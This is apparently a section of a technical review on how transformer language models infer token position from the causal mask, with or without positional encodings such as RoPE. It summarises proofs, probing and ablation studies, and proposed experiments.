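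$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_i\,uW_V=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_i\right)uW_V=uW_V,$$

because softmax weights add up to one. The output doesn't depend on $t$. Adding it to identical residual vectors leaves them identical, and the MLP applies the same function to all of them. The positions therefore still share one vector at the end of the layer. They share one at the input, so they share one after every layer, and neither the model nor a probe can distinguish them.

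Training on such inputs can't teach the heads where to attend either. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) notes that a NoPE head gives every visible token the weight $1/t$ on these inputs, whatever its query and key matrices are, so those matrices get no training signal.

The proof uses only the sum of the attention weights, not their individual sizes. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, extend it to attention weights that depend on position in any way, which covers ALiBi and RoPE. They consider the task of outputting $i/n$ at the $i$th of $n$ tokens, and give the model $n$. If the tokens are identical, the model must output the same number at every position. The best choice is halfway between $1/n$ and 1, which is off by $(1-1/n)/2$ at the first and last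 tokens. This limit doesn't apply to GPT-2 because its position table adds position information to the residual stream, and hence to the values.

Yin and colleagues use identical inputs as a "unit test" of whether a model can access absolute position. They trained 160-million-parameter models on three tasks involving a row of zeros: numbering the zeros, reporting the position of a special marker among them, and outputting 1 and 2 alternately. Models with learned or sinusoidal position vectors scored 94% to 99%. Models with ALiBi, RoPE or T5's relative bias scored 22% to 27% on the first two tasks and 43% to 47% on the third. The comparison didn't include a NoPE model.

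The proof doesn't explain the poor results on the marker task, because the marker differs from the zeros before it. With even attention, a marker at position $t$ has a weight of $1/t$ in its own output, so the output contains its position. The models with relative encodings evidently didn't learn to use such a signal well enough.

Yin and colleagues' StableMask method makes identical inputs distinguishable by changing the softmax. The usual mask gives each later token a score of minus infinity. StableMask instead gives these tokens finite scores that decline with position, includes them in the softmax's total, and then sets their weights to zero. The remaining weights add up to less than one, and their sum grows with position.

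Suppose an input has four identical tokens with scores of 0, and masking changes the scores of the second, third and fourth to $-\ln 2$, $-2\ln 2$ and $-3\ln 2$. At the first token, the visible token adds 1 to the softmax total and the masked tokens add ½, ¼ and ⅛, so the weight left on visible tokens is $1/1.875$, or 53%. It is 84% at the second token, 96% at the third and 100% at the last. An MLP can convert these percentages into positions without a start token. Yin and colleagues note that inputs made of one repeated token are extremely rare in real data, so failing their unit test may not matter much for ordinary text.

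### Which signal do trained models use?

The signals are hard to tell apart because a single head can produce all of them at once. Suppose the value vectors are orthonormal and the first belongs to the start token. The average of the first $t$ vectors then has a component of $1/t$ in the start token's direction and a length of $1/\sqrt t$, and the averages at positions $m < n$ have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{m/n}$. Finding one of these patterns in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that pattern rather than another.

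Trained models may not follow Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction exactly. The construction makes position available after the first layer, but Haviv and colleagues found no position information there when they probed for it. Irie and colleagues' speech model also began averaging over the sentence only in its second layer, so if it counts tokens or compares averages, it probably does so after the first layer.

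Kazemnejad and colleagues gave the same short commands, taken from one of their ten tasks, to a trained NoPE model and to models with other encodings. They compared the NoPE model with each of the others by finding, in each layer, the two heads (one from each model) whose attention patterns were most alike. The NoPE model's patterns were closest to those of T5's relative bias and furthest from those of sinusoidal encoding and RoPE. The researchers conclude that training leads NoPE models towards relative position, although the theorem also allows absolute position.

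This comparison finds only the best-matching pair of heads in each layer, so the other heads could behave quite differently. It also can't identify the underlying signal, because a head that uses counts to add $i-t$ to its scores and a head that compares running averages would both favour recent tokens.

Models may use more than one signal to infer position. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that neither similarity nor variance can fully explain how some models solve order-dependent tasks perfectly, since probes couldn't recover exact position from either. The full vectors may contain other information, such as text-dependent cues like the punctuation in an addition problem.

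Interventions could distinguish between the three explanations. Replacing the start token with a random word would disrupt counting but barely affect the other two signals. Rescaling every attention output to the same length would remove the variance signal and leave the similarities intact. Researchers could disrupt only the similarities by rotating each position's average by a different random amount, while preserving its length and its component in the start token's direction.

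### Limits on counting in long inputs

Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction works for inputs of any length if the model can calculate $1/t$ exactly, but real models store numbers with limited precision. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) shows that a NoPE model with fixed precision can't determine whether an arbitrarily long input contains an even or odd number of a given token. More generally, it can't count in repeating cycles of any length, however many layers or heads it has.

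This is because rounding eventually stops the count. To compute a softmax average, a head adds up the exponentiated scores of the tokens so far. In bfloat16, a running total of ones gets stuck at 256, because the format can't represent 257 and rounds it back to 256. When the same token or phrase keeps repeating, the total never falls and has finitely many possible values, so it must eventually stop changing. Nowak and colleagues show that the weighted sum of the values then settles too. Once both have settled, the head can no longer alternate between "even" and "odd". A start token doesn't prevent this, because it changes only the sums' starting values.

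The theorem shows that counting from the start token can't provide exact positions indefinitely, but the limit may be too high to matter in practice. In the more precise 32-bit format, a running total of ones stops increasing only at about 16.8 million. The theorem also doesn't restrict what a model can do up to some fixed length, such as 1,024 tokens. It assumes that the software adds tokens strictly from left to right, and it doesn't cover models with position embeddings, in which the same token has a different vector at each position.

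Furuya and colleagues put position in the residual stream by adding $i/n$ to each token's vector. They show that one attention layer and one MLP can then approximate a broad class of causal rules at every input length with the same weights. The result applies to inputs that change smoothly from one token to the next, such as closely spaced physical measurements. Word vectors change too abruptly to fit this assumption, so the result doesn't directly apply to language models.

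A model that generates text can also write down intermediate results and use them as further input, so it might keep an exact count in its text even if it can't keep one in its internal vectors. According to *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026), NoPE transformers that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens are Turing complete, so with enough steps they can carry out any computation. The construction uses just one head in one layer, and its window can grow when the model adds a token without dropping an old one. This result is compatible with Nowak and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a model that processes its input once and gives an answer.

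## Do models with positional encoding also infer position from the causal mask?

A model with a positional encoding still has a causal mask, so it could also use the signals that let NoPE models find position. Researchers have found traces of absolute position in the attention of models with RoPE, although RoPE depends only on the distance between tokens. At least some of these traces come from the mask. There is much less evidence that the models' predictions depend on these traces.

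### Three kinds of redundancy

If a model can get position from both its encoding and the causal mask, either source could be enough on its own. The two could also be complementary, with one giving a token's rough place in the text and the other its exact distance from its neighbours. Or the model could use only one of them.

A single ablation can't always distinguish these cases. The table gives invented figures for how much worse the predictions get, as a share of the damage from losing both sources of position information.

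| Relationship between the sources | Remove the encoding | Remove the mask's signal | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Complementary | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Mask's signal unused | 100% | 0% | 100% |

If removing only the mask's signal doesn't hurt performance, the model may not use that signal, or the encoding may be able to replace it. Removing only the encoding would distinguish these two cases. If neither removal hurts performance, researchers have to remove both sources to check whether the task requires position at all. In the same model, the two sources can also be interchangeable for one task and complementary for another.

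### Absolute position in models with RoPE

If attention scores depended on position only through RoPE, pairs of tokens three apart would have the same average score wherever they were in the input. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) tests whether this holds in Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B.

For each head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens and fitted two regressions to the scores. The first has a separate free number for every distance, so it can match any relative pattern. The second adds the query's position $i$ and the key's position $j$. Leakage is the extra share of variance that the second regression explains:

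$$\Delta R^2=R^2_{\text{distance, }i\text{ and }j}-R^2_{\text{distance only}}.$$

The first regression already includes $i-j$, so adding $i$ and $j$ contributes only one linear trend across the input. The measure can therefore miss effects of absolute position that rise and fall.

Leakage averaged only 1.4% to 1.8% of the variance, but it reached 24% in one Mistral head. In the smallest Llama model, leakage was about the same on random tokens as on Wikipedia text, so it doesn't come from the way texts usually begin.

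The mask can cause absolute position to affect attention even if every score depends only on distance. Let $f(d)$ be the score for a token $d$ places back. The attention weight is then

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{Z_i},\qquad Z_i=\sum_{d=0}^{i}e^{f(d)}.$$

The denominator $Z_i$ has $i+1$ terms because the mask hides all later tokens. If the score falls by ln 2 with each step back, the denominator is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 at positions 0 to 3, and approaches 2 at later positions. The current token's share of the attention is therefore 100%, 67%, 57% and 53%, and approaches 50%. The weights differ clearly between positions 0 and 1, but hardly at all between positions 10 and 11.

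This can affect scores in later layers only if position information enters the residual stream. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* describes one way this happens, with or without RoPE. A head can learn to prefer certain tokens regardless of the query. Suppose half of all tokens are preferred, and the head attends only to those whenever at least one is visible. On average, preferred tokens get 50% of the attention at the first position, 75% at the second, 88% at the third and 99.9% at the tenth. The head's average output therefore changes quickly over the first few positions and then settles.

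### Removing the mask

Ruscio and colleagues estimated how much of the leakage comes from the mask by removing the mask and measuring the leakage again on the same pairs.

| Model | Leakage with the mask | Leakage without the mask | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 12% |

They attribute the leakage that disappeared without the causal mask to the softmax denominator, and the remaining leakage to position information in the residual stream. In Llama, removing the mask reduced leakage from 0.296 to 0.114 for queries at the first five positions but made little difference at later positions, as we would expect if the denominator settles within the first few positions.

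Ruscio and colleagues trace some of the remaining leakage to the first token. Position 0 can attend only to itself under the mask, so if every input begins with the same start token, then at each layer the vector at position 0 is the same in every text. In Llama and Mistral, this vector is about 14 times as long as a typical one. Heads that attend to it add a fixed signal to later positions.

Replacing the start token's embedding in Llama with that of a random vocabulary entry removed 40% of the residual-stream part at the first five positions. But the causal mask had already been removed, so position 0 attended to every token and its vector no longer depended on the start token alone. The result shows that the start token matters, but it isn't a direct test of the fixed-vector explanation.

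Attempts to find the parts of the model responsible for the leakage mostly failed. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction in the residual stream that best predicts position reduced leakage by only 3%. Zeroing the 52 heads that attend most to the first token reduced it by 8%, but zeroing 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the leakage comes from many heads and directions.

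The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in the method. They removed the mask without retraining, so the models processed text in a way that never occurred in training. They also assumed that the mask and the residual stream make separate contributions that add together. As an indirect check, they disabled RoPE in two ways, expecting similar increases in leakage. The increases were close in Llama and Mistral, but in Qwen they were 3.2-fold and 2.4-fold.

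A more basic problem is that the definition of leakage uses scores before the softmax, while the explanation concerns weights after it. In the first layer, scores depend only on the tokens and RoPE, so removing the mask can't change them. Yet only about half of the leakage in Mistral's first layer remained without the mask, so the measurements may include some effect of the softmax. The layer-by-layer figures also conflict with the table. In Llama, 50% to 70% of the leakage remained in every layer, which can't average to 35% if both analyses used the same pairs. The conclusion that the mask contributes to leakage is therefore safer than the exact percentages.

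### Does the mask favour early or nearby tokens?

In *Behind RoPE*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) found absolute position in the attention scores of three other models with RoPE: Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. They averaged the scores over 1,000 texts, then subtracted the average score for each distance. If only distance mattered, this would leave no systematic pattern, but one remained in every layer except the first, where the mask can't yet have affected the scores. The remaining differences were mostly between −1 and 1, compared with typical scores between −10 and 10. A difference of 1 multiplies a token's weight by 2.7 relative to the others, so the pattern isn't negligible.

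Kim and colleagues didn't remove the mask from these models. But in a simulation with random vectors, RoPE and no learned weights, attention scores departed from a purely relative pattern only when there was a mask. The researchers leave open whether this departure affects the models' performance.

They also prove that the mask makes scores favour nearby tokens in a simplified network without positional encoding. In the easiest case, the token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Each vector serves as its own query, key and value, and the first layer adds the attention output to it. As with running averages, the $i$th token's vector then has the same dot product with every earlier token's vector, $2/(e+i-1)$. Normalisation creates the preference for nearby tokens because it shrinks the early vectors most. The first token's vector now has length 2, while a late token's is still near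 length 1, so the later of the earlier tokens get higher scores in the second layer.

At the 50th token, the score is 0.018 for the first token and 0.034 for the 49th. That difference would hardly change the attention weights, but in simulations it grew over the next few layers. Learned weights can also amplify it. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter NoPE model whose second-layer scores favoured recent tokens much more strongly than the simulation's. The first MLP temporarily reversed the pattern, and they couldn't explain why.

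Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the mask favours early tokens. They consider how much each input token contributes to a vector after several layers, including indirectly through other tokens. If three tokens each attend evenly to every token the mask allows, these are the contributions to the third token's vector.

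| Attention layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

The first token gains influence because it contributes to the second token's vector, which the third token then uses. Wu and colleagues prove that its share of the influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Their proof covers networks made only of attention, in which each layer's output replaces the previous vector. In GPT-2, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a token's own vector persists and the first token's share should grow more slowly.

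The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues study scores within one layer, while Wu and colleagues study contributions accumulated over several. A head can attend mostly to a nearby token whose vector already contains a lot from the start of the text. Wu and colleagues calculate the balance for ALiBi. If the score falls by $m$ with each step back and there are about $t$ layers, the token with the largest total contribution is roughly

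$$\frac{t}{e^m-1}$$

places back. With 12 layers and $m=0.5$, this is 18 tokens, although each layer's bias is strongest for the current token. RoPE also favours nearby tokens if a model uses only its slowest rotations, but the effect is weaker.

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to use the mask's signal as a general positional encoding. They trained two-layer attention networks to find the label of one of eight items, with the answer always attached to the first or last item. Networks with sinusoidal encoding or RoPE learned to favour both positions, but networks with only the mask learned to favour only the first. Wu and colleagues conclude that the mask only creates a bias towards early tokens, contrary to Kazemnejad and colleagues' suggestion that it imitates a positional encoding.

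The experiment shows only that small attention-only networks failed to learn a preference for the last item. A transformer with MLPs might succeed, because Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction uses an MLP to convert the start token's share of attention into a position, and the networks in the experiment had no MLP between their attention layers.

### Do RoPE and the mask do different jobs?

RoPE can make a head attend a fixed number of tokens back. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads of this kind in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Before RoPE rotates them, the queries in such a head are nearly the same for every token, and so are the keys. The score therefore depends almost entirely on distance:

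$$\text{score}(i,j)\approx\sum_l A_l\cos\big(\theta_l(i-j)+\varphi_l\big).$$

Here $\theta_l$ is the speed of the $l$th rotation, and $A_l$ and $\varphi_l$ hardly change with the token. The fast and medium rotations together produce a peak at one distance, while the slow ones contribute little. The heads kept their patterns on random text, as we would expect if token content hardly affects them.

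*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that a single NoPE head can't learn to attend reliably to the current or previous token, even with a causal mask. If a token occurs twice, both occurrences have the same key in the first layer, so they get the same score and neither can get more than half of the attention. A head with RoPE can give them different scores, and Gemma-7B has heads that do this in its first layer. The proof doesn't rule out that a NoPE model could do the same by combining several heads over several layers.

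These results suggest that models get exact distances between tokens from RoPE and rough absolute position, mostly near the start of the sequence, from the causal mask. The evidence for RoPE's role is good, but the evidence for the mask's role shows only that the position information is present, and the model may not use it.

In GPT-2, the division may be reversed. Averaging the position table in groups of ten leaves only rough positions, but the model still distinguishes neighbouring tokens, probably with help from the mask. The table and the mask seem at least partly interchangeable for distinguishing neighbouring tokens.

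### Making the table and the mask disagree

Shifting position numbers makes GPT-2's two sources of position information conflict. If a sentence starts at position 101 instead of position 1, the table marks its fifth word as position 105, but the mask still lets that word attend to only a few tokens.

*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* measured the effect of shifting positions by checking whether models assigned a higher probability to grammatical sentences than to their ungrammatical counterparts. Shifting sharply reduced the scores of GPT-2, OPT and BART, which all use a causal mask in at least part of the model, but had much less effect on RoBERTa, which has no causal mask. In GPT-2, more than 70% of sentences had their lowest perplexity without any shift.

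The researchers suggest that shifting hurts because it conflicts with position information that causal models learn in training. RoBERTa's stability fits this explanation, since it has no causal mask to conflict with the shifted positions. But GPT-2 could also fail without making a separate estimate of position from the mask. In training, position 105 always follows about 100 tokens of text, so the model may handle that position's vector poorly when much less text comes before it. The loss of position 0's unusual vector probably isn't the main cause, because the tests appear to keep a special token at the first position.

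On six other tasks, shifting usually lowered the accuracy of OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, although many individual prompts worked best with a shift. Accuracy fell more in the larger models, which is surprising because Voita and colleagues found fewer clear position neurons in larger OPT models. A model may therefore depend heavily on position without dedicated position neurons.

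The shifting tests show that the models use the table, since changing it alone makes predictions worse. They don't show whether the table and the mask are interchangeable or complementary, because conflicting signals could make predictions worse in either case.

### Removing RoPE after training

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* removed RoPE partway through training, which left the causal mask as the only source of position information. The paper trained each version of a 494-million-parameter model on about 16 billion tokens in total.

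| When they removed RoPE | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.77 |
| Halfway through | 22.42 |
| After seven eighths of training | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

With 2 billion tokens of further training, the model did as well without RoPE as with it. The comparison isn't exact, because this last phase used a higher learning rate. But the same approach worked on models already trained by other developers. SmolLM-1.7B averaged 60.6% on six standard tests after losing RoPE and training on another 20 billion tokens, compared with 60.3% before.

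RoPE and the mask are therefore interchangeable only after the model has had time to adapt. The original model may have made little use of the mask's signal and learned to rely on it only during further training. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do without RoPE, but not how much the original model relied on the mask.

Removing RoPE also improved retrieval from long texts. A smaller SmolLM model without RoPE retrieved a hidden number 75% of the time from texts twice as long as its training inputs, compared with 48% for the original model with YaRN.

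### Why would training keep several sources?

The first row of the table shows that training works less well without RoPE, even though the causal mask alone is eventually enough. RoPE apparently helps the model learn something that it can keep after RoPE is removed.

The researchers' explanation is that an untrained NoPE model attends almost evenly to all visible tokens. They prove that if the token vectors start out close together, attention stays nearly even in every layer, and the gradients that would teach a head to prefer certain positions are small. RoPE can give tokens at different distances different attention scores from the first training step. In untrained models, the gradients pushing heads to attend to the current or previous token were larger with RoPE than with NoPE, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

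Models with positional encoding still have the causal mask's position signal because next-token training requires the mask. The signal is present even in an untrained model, so training doesn't have to develop it.

A model could also benefit from using both the positional encoding and the causal mask. If two estimates of position have independent errors of the same typical size, averaging them makes the typical error about 29% smaller. Training could therefore favour using both even if either alone were nearly good enough. None of these studies tests this.

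### What a single ablation can miss

Removing a source of position information can have different effects at different positions. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) studied a model that predicts the amino acids in proteins, which usually begin with methionine. Removing RoPE left the model's prediction of methionine at position 0 intact, but the part of the model responsible then predicted methionine everywhere, because RoPE had been suppressing that prediction at later positions. A test at position 0 alone would therefore suggest that RoPE was unnecessary.

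The result also depends on what replaces the position signal, since a wrong signal can do more harm than a missing or blurred one. In the same model, removing RoPE didn't prevent the correct prediction at position 0, but applying the rotation for a later position weakened the attention to the start token that supports this prediction. In GPT-2, shifting the position vectors does more harm than averaging them in small groups.

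A model may still use a source of position even if removing that source has little effect. Researchers could test this in GPT-2 by averaging the position table within groups of ten positions, averaging the outputs of the early, broadly attending heads within the same groups, and then making both changes in one run. If each change had little effect alone but the two together did a lot of damage, the table and those heads would be largely interchangeable sources of local order. Researchers should measure this before any retraining, because retraining could teach the model to get the order from somewhere else.
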